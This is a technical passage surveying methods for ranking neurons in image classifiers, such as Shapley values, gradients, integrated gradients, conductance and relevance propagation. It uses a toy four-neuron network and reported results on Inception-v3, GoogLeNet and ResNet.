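√(2·ln(2/δ)·s²/t) + (7/3)·ln(2/δ)/(t − 1)

on each side, where t is the number of measurements, s² is their variance and δ is the accepted probability of error. More measurements narrow the interval, so effort goes to the filters near the boundary.

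On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this selective sampling needed 8.7% as many measurements as sampling every filter equally, and the two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.988. Stopping early saved roughly another factor of ten.

The values outside the top group are still very uncertain. If the filters of Inception-v3 shared its 74% accuracy equally, each would get about 0.004 percentage points, but one image out of 128 changes the measured accuracy by 0.8 points. The algorithm can find filters that stand out, but it can't reliably rank the thousands of filters with values near zero.

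### Results for the whole network and for one class

Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change the accuracy. Many of the top 100 filters were in early layers and detected features such as brightness or vertical stripes. These features are useful for almost any class, so this ranking does little to explain why the network predicts "zebra".

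To rank filters for a single class, Ghorbani and Zou use that class's recall instead of overall accuracy. They exclude the 20% of filters (about 3,400) that contributed most to overall accuracy, then take the top 100 from the rest. For each of the four classes they show (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the top 40 filters sharply reduced recognition of the class. The selected filters were more often in later layers. One filter for "zebra" responded to diagonal stripes, and one for "dumbbell" responded to people with visible arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells.

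The exclusion means that a general edge detector can't appear on the list, even if it is essential for recognising zebras. The list shows roughly which filters matter for zebras and not for most other classes, which is useful but not a complete account of the prediction. The rule may also remove some of the neurons that people find easiest to understand. In the network that Bau and colleagues examined, the neurons that mattered for many classes matched labelled visual concepts better than those that mattered for one class or none.

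A less drastic alternative is to subtract a filter's average Shapley value across all classes from its value for "zebra". This would favour zebra-specific filters without banning any filter outright. The average is the same as the filter's value for overall accuracy, because Shapley values add across measures and ImageNet's validation set has the same number of images for every class, which makes overall accuracy the average of the class recalls.

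Changing V can substantially change the ranking of filters. Ghorbani and Zou measured how much each filter contributed to adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make the network misclassify it. The filters' contributions to these attacks had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with their contributions to accuracy. Removing the 16 filters that contributed most to the attacks cut the attacks' success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and lowered accuracy on normal images from 74% to 67%. The network without these filters would still be vulnerable to an attack designed specifically for it.

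Negative values can also identify filters to remove to improve a model. In a SqueezeNet that classified faces by gender, removing the filters that hurt accuracy most on a balanced set of faces raised accuracy for Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%.

### Averaging over broken networks

The Shapley formula gives equal weight to every subset size, so half of that weight goes to networks with more than half of their neurons missing, a condition they were never trained for. These networks add little to a neuron's score if V is accuracy, which is near zero with or without that neuron, but they can add a lot if V is a class logit, which can still change when the neuron is removed.

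Using accuracy therefore avoids much of the noise but handles redundancy less well. Suppose the four-neuron network is part of a larger one that works normally until 10% of its neurons are gone and then fails completely. Removing neuron 3 counts only if it happens within the first 10% of a removal order, so neuron 3 gets a value of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Removing neuron 1 counts only if both it and neuron 2 are removed within the first 10%, with neuron 2 removed first. This has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.005, so neuron 1 gets a value of 0.005 × 2 = 0.01. The final collapse is equally likely to happen at any neuron's removal, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Neuron 1's value is now a fifth of neuron 3's, whereas it was twice as large in the small network.

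Real networks fail more gradually, but Inception-v3 stops working after losing about 10% of its filters at random. The values estimated for its filters must therefore come almost entirely from networks with at least 90% of their filters intact. These values are likely to reveal large groups of filters whose joint removal weakens the network, but they could easily miss a pair of filters that back each other up.

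### Does the removal test favour a removal score?

Ghorbani and Zou compared their ranking with neuron conductance, a score that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Removing the top 30 filters by Shapley value reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3 to the level of random guessing, and conductance needed about twice as many. The comparison for "carousel" was similar:

| Filters removed | Recall, Shapley ranking | Recall, conductance ranking |
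|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 20% | 64% |
| Top 20 | 8% | 40% |

The experiment used 25 images to estimate the values for each class and another 25 to test them. With the top ten filters removed, the network recognised 5 of the 25 test carousels under one ranking and 16 under the other. The difference is large for such a small test, but it concerns a single class.

The test also favours the Shapley value, which is itself an average of the accuracy lost when filters are replaced with their means. Conductance defines importance differently, and a high conductance score doesn't imply that removing the filter will cause the steepest fall in accuracy. The result shows that Shapley values are better at finding filters whose removal lowers accuracy, but not that conductance is wrong about how filters contribute to a particular prediction. The face experiment favours removal-based scores in the same way.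 Removing filters chosen by conductance raised average accuracy from 84.9% to 88.7%, while removing those chosen by Shapley value raised it to 91.7%.

Single removal also did worse than the Shapley ranking on the four classes, even though both score filters by removing them. This suggests that interactions between filters matter. But with 25 images, recall can change only in steps of 4 points, and removing one filter out of 17,216 will often change no prediction, which would leave most filters tied at zero. Shapley sampling also removes filters from networks that have already lost others, where one more removal is more likely to change a prediction, so part of its advantage may come from finer measurements. Scoring single removals by the class logit, which changes continuously, would be a fairer comparison.

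### Cost and newer estimators

Testing the removal of a single neuron from the last convolutional layer can be quick, because only the layers after it have to be recomputed. Shapley values take far longer to compute. For overall accuracy on Inception-v3, Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Conductance took 19 hours on the same machines, so it saved little time in that setting. With a thousand classes, a separate run for each class would take a lot of computation.

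Newer methods try to take fewer measurements of neurons that won't rank among the most critical. In each round of the method in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) draw one random subset of players (here, neurons) and measure how its value changes when each player is added or, if already included, removed. Comparing players on the same subset cancels some of the noise when their estimates tend to be too high or too low together. A round takes n + 1 measurements for n players, compared with 2n for measuring each contribution separately.

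Kolpaczki and colleagues also found that the best method for estimating all the values is not necessarily the best for finding the top few. This matters when borrowing estimators from pruning, because pruning needs to identify the least important neurons. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (Adamczewski, Li and van Gool, 2024) compares such estimators by their benefit and the computation they require.

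The sampling method would need changes before it could work on a network like Inception-v3. Each round would take 17,217 measurements. The method also draws all subset sizes equally often, so about nine in ten subsets would leave the network unable to function.

Vahedifar and colleagues used Ghorbani and Zou's estimator on ResNet-18 to decide which filters to protect while the network learns new tasks. Plain sampling took 97 minutes for a sequence of ten tasks. Stopping early roughly halved the time needed to estimate the values, and the bandit step halved it again, a much smaller reduction than Ghorbani and Zou reported. The standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.008 to 0.018. Vahedifar and colleagues consider the ranking stable because final accuracy varied little between runs, but accuracy would also stay the same if each run selected different but interchangeable filters. Anyone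 using the ranking as an explanation would need to compare the lists of filters from different runs.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (*Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, 2025) calculated neurons' Shapley values in small fully connected networks on MNIST, for overall accuracy and for each digit. They trained networks with 200 hidden neurons, some with a penalty on large weights and some without. Removing the 40 neurons with the highest values reduced the penalised networks' accuracy to chance, while the unpenalised ones still reached about 50%. In the penalised networks, removing the other 160 neurons caused no loss of accuracy. A list of 40 critical neurons would therefore be nearly complete for a penalised network but miss much of the computation in an unpenalised one, even though both have the same layout and recognise over 90% of digits.

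## Ranking neurons by gradients and path integrals

Scoring every neuron by removing it takes thousands of runs through the network. Backpropagation needs only one forward and one backward pass to compute the gradient of a class logit with respect to every neuron's activation. This gradient is the rate at which the logit changes with the activation. Several importance scores use these gradients, but they differ in what they multiply the gradient by and in whether they measure it only at the actual image or also at points between the image and a baseline.

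### The gradient at the image

For a neuron with activation aⱼ and a class logit y, the simplest score is

gradientⱼ = ∂y/∂aⱼ.

The gradient method uses no baseline or path. A channel has one gradient for each position in its map, so the method needs a rule for combining them. *Choose Your Neuron* (Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2018) averages them over the map.

In the four-neuron network, the gradient is (0, 0, 1, 0.1). Neurons 1 and 2 get zero because together they are well above the cap, so a slight change in either one has no effect. Because of this saturation, ranking by gradient misses the two neurons that contribute most of the logit.

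The gradient also depends on the neuron's scale. The tenfold rescaling of neuron 3 described earlier changes no prediction, but it cuts the neuron's gradient from 1 to 0.1, the same as neuron 4's.

A class-level ranking is only useful if it holds across images of the class. Selvaraju and colleagues checked this in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network they had fine-tuned to recognise animals. Over 10,000 images, the rank correlation between neuron scores averaged 0.817 for images of the same class and 0.076 across pairs of classes. They suggest this is because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, with a constant gradient inside each piece, and images of the same class fall into the same piece more often than images of different classes.

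These correlations show that the ranking is repeatable and specific to the class, but not that it is faithful. If all the layers after the chosen one were linear, the gradient would be the weight from each neuron to the class logit, and the correlation within a class would be exactly 1 whatever the images showed. VGG-16 may come fairly close to this, since Selvaraju and colleagues found that the scores depended only weakly on image features and could be computed for a class from photographs of other things. A stable ranking can also be consistently wrong, as when the gradient ranks neurons 1 and 2 last for every image that saturates them.

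### Gradient times activation

Multiplying the gradient by the activation removes the dependence on scale:

scoreⱼ = aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ.

Neuron 3 scores 0.5 both before the rescaling (0.5 × 1) and after it (5 × 0.1). The four scores are (0, 0, 0.5, 0.3). Melander and colleagues generalize the score by replacing aⱼ with aⱼ − a′ⱼ, where a′ⱼ is the neuron's activation at a baseline. The simple form uses a baseline of zero.

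The product estimates how much the logit would fall if the neuron were set to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant as the activation falls to zero. In the four-neuron network the estimate is exact, so the scores equal the single-removal scores, including the zeros for the redundant pair. The method is therefore a substitute for single removal that takes less computation, but it also fails to detect the importance of redundant neurons.

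Assuming a constant gradient can also make the score too high. Suppose the output is ReLU(a − 1) and a = 1.1. The output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so the score is 1.1, eleven times the output. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) describes this overshoot for an activation just below the threshold. The gradient is actually zero there, but the overshoot does occur just above the threshold.

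### Integrated gradients at a hidden layer

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced for pixels, avoids both errors by measuring the gradient at many points between a baseline and the actual input. To score neurons, one can treat a hidden layer's activations as the input:

IGⱼ = (aⱼ − a′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂aⱼ (a′ + α(a − a′)) dα.

The path is a straight line in activation space from the baseline activations a′ (at α = 0) to the actual activations a (at α = 1). The baseline can be zero for every neuron or the layer's activations on a baseline image.

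With a zero baseline, the activations of neurons 1 and 2 are both α at point α on the path. Their sum is 2α, which reaches the cap at α = ½. The gradient for neuron 1 is 2 before that point and 0 after it, so

IG₁ = 1 · (∫₀^½ 2 dα + ∫_½¹ 0 dα) = 1.

Neuron 2 gets the same score. Neurons 3 and 4 have constant gradients, so their scores stay at 0.5 and 0.3. The scores (1, 1, 0.5, 0.3) add up to 2.8, the full logit. The scores in a layer always sum to the difference between the output at the actual activations and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

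These are also the Shapley values that the four neurons had with a zero baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, notes that integrated gradients is the Aumann–Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for costs that vary continuously. But the two methods don't always agree. If neuron 2's activation were 0.5 instead of 1, the Shapley values of neurons 1 and 2 would be 1.5 and 0.5, while integrated gradients would give 1.33 and 0.67. They differ because the Shapley value switches neurons fully on or off in every combination, while the straight path turns them all up together and so never passes through a state in which one neuron is on and the other is off.

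### Internal influence

Leino and colleagues average the gradient over P, the distribution of interest mentioned earlier:

influenceⱼ = ∫ ∂y/∂aⱼ (x) P(x) dx.

The score uses a baseline only if P includes one. If P is a single image, the score is the plain gradient. If P is a line of images from a baseline image to the actual one, the score resembles integrated gradients without the factor aⱼ − a′ⱼ. If all four activations grow in proportion along that line, the influences in the four-neuron network are (1, 1, 1, 0.1). Neuron 3 now ties with neurons 1 and 2 because the score doesn't account for its activation being half as large as theirs.

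Leino and colleagues derive the formula from three conditions. In a linear model, an input's influence must equal its coefficient. The score must depend only on how the network behaves on inputs that P covers, and it must weight parts of P in proportion to their probability. Only the average gradient meets these conditions, and two more conditions extend it to hidden neurons. They consider the restriction to inputs that P covers the most important condition, because a network's behaviour on inputs unlike its data is unpredictable.

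That is a good argument against a path of half-darkened photographs, but using only real photographs can hide a neuron's effect. If every image of the class saturates neurons 1 and 2, averaging over those images still gives both neurons a score of zero, while the artificial images reveal the pair's effect.

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that influence can have the wrong sign. Suppose a neuron computes −x and the output equals the neuron's activation. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the output falls from 0 to −1, yet the neuron's influence is +1. Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures how sensitive the output is to the neuron, so influences need not add up to the output. That answers the objection about signs, because raising the neuron's activation would raise the output. The reply doesn't address scale, which affects influence as it does the plain gradient, so comparing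 two neurons makes sense only if their activations have similar ranges.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the pixels and measure how much of the result flows through each hidden neuron. For an image x and a baseline image x′, which is black in their experiments, a neuron's conductance is

condⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂aⱼ) · (∂aⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα.

The sum runs over pixels i. The path is a straight line in pixel space, so the image gradually brightens from black. Like integrated gradients, conductance is complete, meaning that the scores in any one layer add up to the difference between the outputs for the input image and the black one.

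Computing the formula directly is slow because it involves the gradient of every neuron with respect to every pixel. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut. Moving the sum inside the integral and applying the chain rule turns the pixel terms into the rate at which the neuron's own activation changes along the path:

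condⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂aⱼ) · (daⱼ/dα) dα.

In practice, one brightens the image in steps, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the neuron's activation since the previous step, and sums the products. Conductance is therefore integrated gradients applied at the hidden layer, along the path its activations follow as the image brightens.

The curve can change the ranking. Suppose neuron 1 rises from 0 to 1 during the first half of the brightening and neuron 2 does so during the second half. Neuron 1 alone raises the logit by 2 and reaches the cap, so its conductance is 2 and neuron 2's is 0, even though the two neurons are interchangeable at the actual image.

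| Score | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Internal influence along a path from zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients at the layer, from zero | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Conductance, if neuron 2 switches on late | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that an activation can also rise and then fall along the path. Conductance can therefore credit a neuron that is inactive on the actual image. Suppose the output is min(1, a + b). As the image brightens, a rises to 1, then b rises to 1, then a falls back to 0. Neuron a gets a conductance of 1 and neuron b gets 0, even though setting a to zero on the actual image would change nothing. Integrated gradients along the straight path would assign 0 to neuron a and 1 to neuron b.

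An advantage of conductance is that every activation pattern on its path comes from an image, even if an unusually dark one, whereas the straight path can pass through patterns that no image produces. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls conductance arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, and notes that recent benchmarks of gradient-based scores omit it.

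### Comparing the scores on GoogLeNet

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three other scores on GoogLeNet, an early Inception network, using 5,484 filters. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, zeroed their outputs one at a time and recorded each drop in the predicted class's logit. They then correlated the drops with the conductance scores, and repeated the process for the other three scores.

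A second experiment tested whether the scores pick out filters useful for recognising a class. It used four sets of five classes, such as five kinds of boat or ship, with about 30 training images and 20 test images per class. For each score, a simple linear classifier was trained on the filters with the highest totals for any of the five classes. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Score | Correlation with single removal | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
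|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Gradient times activation has the highest correlation, but Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that removing filters one at a time favours it, since both measure the effect of changing one filter while the rest stay fixed. This advantage can be large. In the four-neuron network, gradient times activation has a correlation of 1 with single removal, while integrated gradients has one of −0.84 because it gives credit to the redundant pair. The test is more informative about activation and internal influence, which it doesn't favour and which did much worse.

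Removing several filters together is a better test of redundancy. When filters were removed in order of conductance, the network's prediction changed after 3.7 filters on average, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Removing the top ten filters by internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 images. Dhamdhere and colleagues don't report this result for gradient times activation, conductance's closest rival. Ghorbani and Zou later found that removing the filters ranked highest by Shapley value did more damage than removing those ranked highest by conductance.

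In the classifier experiment, conductance has the clearest advantage when few filters are selected. With 20 filters, its lead over gradient times activation is 3.4 points, or about 14 of at most 400 test images. The experiment also trains a new classifier, so it measures how much information the filters carry about the classes. GoogLeNet may not use that information in the same way.

Internal influence did poorly here but well in the VGG16 experiments of Leino and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Leino and colleagues compared influence only with activation, which influence also beat on GoogLeNet. They also averaged influence over real images of the class instead of along a path from a black image.

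### Removing filters from ResNet-152

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* tested conductance as a way to rank neurons across many images. The experiment averaged each neuron's conductance over the training images, using a black baseline and the network's confidence in the correct class as the target, then set neurons to zero in order of rank. In an early convolutional layer, removing the highest-ranked neurons first quickly destroyed the network's accuracy, while removing the lowest-ranked first preserved it better than random removal. In the second-to-last layer, which is fully connected, the order made little difference. The paper suggests this is because a classifier with 1,000 classes spreads importance evenly over that layer.

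Averaging only over images of lemons, the one class tested, gave a class-specific ranking. Removing the top-ranked neurons in either layer quickly reduced the network's recognition of lemons. When only the top neurons in the convolutional layer remained, the network recognised lemons very accurately, but its accuracy on the median class fell below the level for random removal. The removal result is stronger evidence than the high accuracy on lemons, because a damaged network that classified every image as a lemon would also recognise every lemon.

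Conductance can also be limited to part of an image by summing over only the pixels in that part. In a photograph of two traffic lights, the experiment ranked neurons by their conductance for the right-hand light alone. Removing the top 1% raised the network's confidence from 0.981 to 0.996, but the pixel-level explanation moved from the right-hand light to the left-hand one. Redundancy can therefore come from the photograph as well as from the network, since neurons that matter for one object may look dispensable when the image contains another.

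### The baseline

The choice of baseline can move neurons from the top of a ranking to the bottom. With each neuron's mean on other classes as the baseline, integrated gradients gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0), which again matches the Shapley values and rules out neuron 4. If the baseline is instead a black image, suppose neuron 1 outputs 1 on it because it responds to dark areas, while the other three neurons output 0. Neurons 1 and 2 have then already reached their shared cap at the start of the path. The scores become (0, 0, 0.5, 0.3), the same as gradient times activation, so integrating no longer helps identify the redundant neurons.

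*Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives an even smaller example, the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where the correct attribution depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second input gets the full 1 because only that input changes.

A score's baseline should therefore match the replacement value in any removal test that checks it. *FlyHack* (2026) tested this on vision models whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections in a nervous system. It compared attribution scores for single connections with the measured effect of replacing each connection's value with zero, its mean, or its value on a contrasting input. Scores predicted the size of the effect better when their baseline matched the replacement, especially if they came from a single gradient instead of a path. The most important connections ranked highly under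 all three baselines, which suggests that short lists depend less on the choice of baseline. However, the test covered connections in an unusual kind of network, not channels in a standard classifier.

### The number of steps

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over m points on the path. If m = 1 and the point is the actual image, integrated gradients reduces to gradient times activation. In the four-neuron network, neuron 1's score is then 0. It rises to 0.5 with 4 evenly spaced points, 0.8 with 10 and 0.98 with 100. With 4 points, neuron 1 ties with neuron 3, which should score half as much as neuron 1.

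Completeness requires the four scores to add up to 2.8. With 10 steps they add up to only 2.4, so the approximation is too coarse and needs more steps. Even a correct total wouldn't guarantee that the individual scores are correct.

Melander and colleagues use 10 steps to approximate the path integral for ResNet-50. Scoring 16 layers on 50,000 images took 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.3 hours for a version of gradient times activation. The extra computation doesn't always help. On a small digit classifier, Shrikumar and colleagues took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from baseline, reset them all to baseline at once, and compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 with 10 steps, 255.7 with 100, and 255.3 with a single gradient multiplied by the difference from baseline.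 They warn against generalising from these similar errors, because the single gradient fails when neurons saturate.

Recent evidence on convolutional networks doesn't settle whether integrating gradients along a path is worth the extra computation. Melander and colleagues found that gradient times activation, integrated gradients and a version that averages over noisy copies of the image all concentrated a channel's contributions in similarly few positions. The methods could produce similarly concentrated maps without selecting the same channels. *NeurFlow* (2025), which scores connections between neurons in GoogLeNet, reports higher correlations for integrated gradients than for the plain gradient.

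### Pooling over positions and images

The sign of a channel's score can depend on whether its gradients are multiplied by its activations at each position or averaged first. Suppose a channel has activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and gradients (1, −1, −1, −1) over four positions. Multiplying at each position and adding the products gives 4, so the channel supports the class. Averaging the gradients first gives −0.5, which multiplied by the total activation gives −2. The negative gradients are at positions where the activation is zero, so the first calculation better estimates the effect of removing the channel.

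Dhamdhere et al. and Melander et al. both sum over positions, which preserves completeness. Taking the mean instead would give the same ranking within a layer, where all maps are the same size, but not across layers. The mean divides the sum by 3,136 for a 56 × 56 map in an early layer and by 49 for a 7 × 7 map in a later one, which puts the early layer's channels at a 64-fold disadvantage.

If the target is a probability, as it is for Leino and colleagues, averaging over a class's images gives more weight to those the classifier is uncertain about. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. An uncertain image therefore counts about 25 times as much as a confident one with the same logit gradients, so a few ambiguous images can dominate the ranking. Using a logit as the target avoids this weighting.

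### Signed or absolute values

Positive and negative contributions can cancel within a channel. If channel A contributes (3, −3, 0, 0) over four positions and channel B contributes (1, 0, 0, 0), the signed totals are 0 and 1, so B ranks first. Adding absolute values gives 6 and 1, and adding only the positive parts gives 3 and 1, so A ranks first either way. The signed total is closest to the effect of removing the whole channel. The other two totals show that channel A contributes at some positions, which may matter to someone studying how the network uses different parts of the image.

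This choice probably matters most in early layers. Melander and colleagues found that in ResNet-50's early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, and that this relationship weakened in later layers. They use only the positive contributions to find groups of channels that act together. Their main text describes separating the signs before summing over positions, but the formula in their supplement sums first, which would give channel A a value of 0 instead of 3.

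Dropping negative scores also removes neurons that count against the class, and a reduced network may need some of these. Leino and colleagues searched over how many of the most positive and most negative neurons to keep, and found selections that outperformed the full VGG16. The best selections used less than a quarter of the layer. Ranking by absolute value would also include both positive and negative neurons, but a reader would need the signs to know which ones support the class.

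## Ranking neurons by relevance propagation, and the settings chosen for clear heatmaps

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores every neuron with one forward and one backward pass, as the simplest gradient methods do. It starts with the class logit and passes that value backwards, dividing the amount each neuron receives, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed into it. Researchers developed LRP to make heatmaps of how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, and they have mostly chosen its settings by judging those heatmaps. A neuron ranking comes from the same backward pass, read at a hidden layer instead of at the pixels, so settings that make a heatmap clearer can also change which neurons rank highest.

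### The basic rule

Suppose neuron j adds up the contributions zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the layer below and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. If the sum is zⱼ and neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, neuron i receives the share

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

Neuron i's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from all the neurons it feeds into. A channel's relevance is the sum of the relevance at every position in its map. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) calls the central property of this rule conservation: the shares neuron j passes back add up to its own relevance, Rⱼ, so every layer has the same total relevance.

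For example, if a neuron with relevance 1 receives contributions of 2, 1 and −2, which sum to 1, the inputs receive relevances of 2, 1 and −2. The third input has negative relevance because it lowers the neuron's output.

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times activation. At the last layer, the logit is y = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ, so neuron j gets Rⱼ = aⱼwⱼ, and wⱼ is the gradient ∂y/∂aⱼ. If neuron j is active, its activation aⱼ equals its sum zⱼ, which means that Rⱼ/zⱼ is also ∂y/∂aⱼ. One layer down, the relevance of neuron i is therefore

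Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ = aᵢ · ∂y/∂aᵢ.

Inactive neurons have no relevance to pass on and block the gradient, so they change neither side. The same argument applies to each lower layer.

The two scores are equal only if zⱼ includes the neuron's bias. Some of the relevance then goes to the bias, so the neurons' scores no longer add up to the logit. In the four-neuron network, where y = 2 − 2h + a₃ + 0.1·a₄ and h = 0, the basic rule gives the neurons scores of (0, 0, 0.5, 0.3), and the remaining 2 of the 2.8 logit goes to the constant term.

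Leaving the constant out of the sum restores conservation but makes the scores worse. Neurons 3 and 4 then split the whole 2.8 in proportion to 0.5 and 0.3, so they get 1.75 and 1.05, and neurons 1 and 2 still get 0.

### Rules that change the shares

The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator so that it can't be zero:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ.

Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, set ε to 0.000001, which leaves the shares almost unchanged. A larger ε absorbs some of the relevance. With ε = 1, the three inputs in the example would get 1, 0.5 and −1, half their shares under the basic rule. These inputs keep their order, but neurons that feed into several others can change order, because ε absorbs a larger fraction of the relevance from neurons with small sums.

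The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. If zᵢⱼ⁺ is the contribution when it is positive and zero otherwise, the rule is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ + γ·zᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γ·Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ.

With γ = 1, the numerators in the example are 4, 2 and −2. The denominator is 1 + 3 = 4, so the shares are 1, 0.5 and −0.5. As γ grows, the negative share shrinks towards zero. This limiting case is called the z⁺ rule.

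The alpha-beta rule divides positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α·zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β·zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α + β = 1.

Here zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the sums of neuron j's positive and negative contributions. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺ rule again. Another established choice is α = 2 and β = −1.

| Rule | Input contributing 2 | Input contributing 1 | Input contributing −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
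| Basic (γ = 0) | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| γ = 0.25 | 1.43 | 0.71 | −1.14 |
| γ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| γ = 10 | 0.71 | 0.35 | −0.06 |
| z⁺ (very large γ) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | −1 |

The second and third inputs have relevances of (1 + γ)/(1 + 3γ) and −2/(1 + 3γ), which are equal in absolute value when γ = 1. The two inputs with the largest absolute relevances are the first and third when γ is below 1, and the first and second when γ is above 1.

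If the three inputs feed directly into the class logit, removing the third raises the logit from 1 to 3, as large a change as removing the first. The basic rule reflects this exactly. A high γ would leave the third input off a list of the top two despite this effect, but the same setting removes distracting negative patches from a heatmap.

The alpha-beta rule can distort a ranking in the opposite direction. If the third contribution were −0.01 instead of −2, it would still be the only negative one, so with β = −1 it would still get a relevance of −1 and rank above the input that contributes 1.

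### Which layers' rules affect a ranking

Users of LRP usually apply different rules in different parts of a network, a combination called a composite. LRP propagates relevance backwards from the output, so a neuron's score depends only on the rules used in later layers. A high γ in the first few layers can therefore greatly change the heatmap without affecting the ranking of neurons in the last convolutional layer.

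In a ResNet, only average pooling and one fully connected layer lie between the last convolutional layer and the logits. Each logit is therefore a weighted sum of the channels' average activations plus a bias, and the basic rule gives each channel its exact contribution to that sum. Any γ above zero in the fully connected layer makes these scores less accurate. Channel rankings in earlier layers are harder to judge because the logit is not a simple weighted sum of those channels' activations.

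Conservation also affects rankings that cover several layers. In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) count it as an advantage that LRP scores don't need to be normalised separately for each layer. But if every layer has the same total relevance, a channel in a 64-channel layer has, on average, eight times the relevance of a channel in a 512-channel layer. Comparing raw scores across layers therefore favours layers with fewer channels, which in VGG-16 are the early ones.

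### Networks that compute the same function

The rules can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, identify this as a general problem for methods that propagate scores by rules.

The four-neuron network shows how large the effect can be. Its capped term, min(1, a₁ + a₂), can also be built as p − g, where p = ReLU(a₁ + a₂) and g = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1). The logit is then y = 2p − 2g + a₃ + 0.1·a₄, which is still 2.8 because p = 2 and g = 1. The z⁺ rule divides the 2.8 in proportion to the positive contributions, which are 4 from p, 0.5 from neuron 3 and 0.3 from neuron 4. Neuron p gets 2.33 and passes half to each of neurons 1 and 2.

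The scores are therefore (1.17, 1.17, 0.29, 0.18), so the redundant pair ranks highest. In the original version, the z⁺ rule gives that pair zero because h, the only neuron they feed into, is inactive. The basic rule gives (0, 0, 0.5, 0.3) in both versions, since gradient times activation depends only on the function.

The problem often comes from batch normalisation, which rescales a channel's values by amounts that are fixed after training. Before running LRP, Pahde and colleagues merge this step into a neighbouring convolutional or fully connected layer, which they call canonisation. The merging doesn't change the model's predictions.

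Canonisation usually improved the heatmaps. On DenseNet-121, a network in which many layers connect directly to one another, it raised a faithfulness score for a composite called EpsilonPlus from 0.26 to 0.33. On EfficientNet-B0, however, it lowered the score for the rule with α = 2 and β = −1 from 0.29 to 0.20. These scores concern pixels, but canonisation also changes the relevance of hidden neurons, so two neuron rankings are comparable only if both networks were canonised or neither was.

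### Reading a channel's relevance for a class

To rank channels for "dog", LRP starts from the "dog" output alone and adds up the relevance that reaches each channel in the chosen layer. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), a method by Achtibat and colleagues, then shows where in the image a channel's relevance comes from. It sets the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero and continues the backward pass to the pixels. This produces a separate heatmap for each channel, with values that add up to that channel's relevance. In one photograph of a dog, a channel that responds to fur had more relevance than one that responds to eyes, and an ordinary heatmap would have merged the two.

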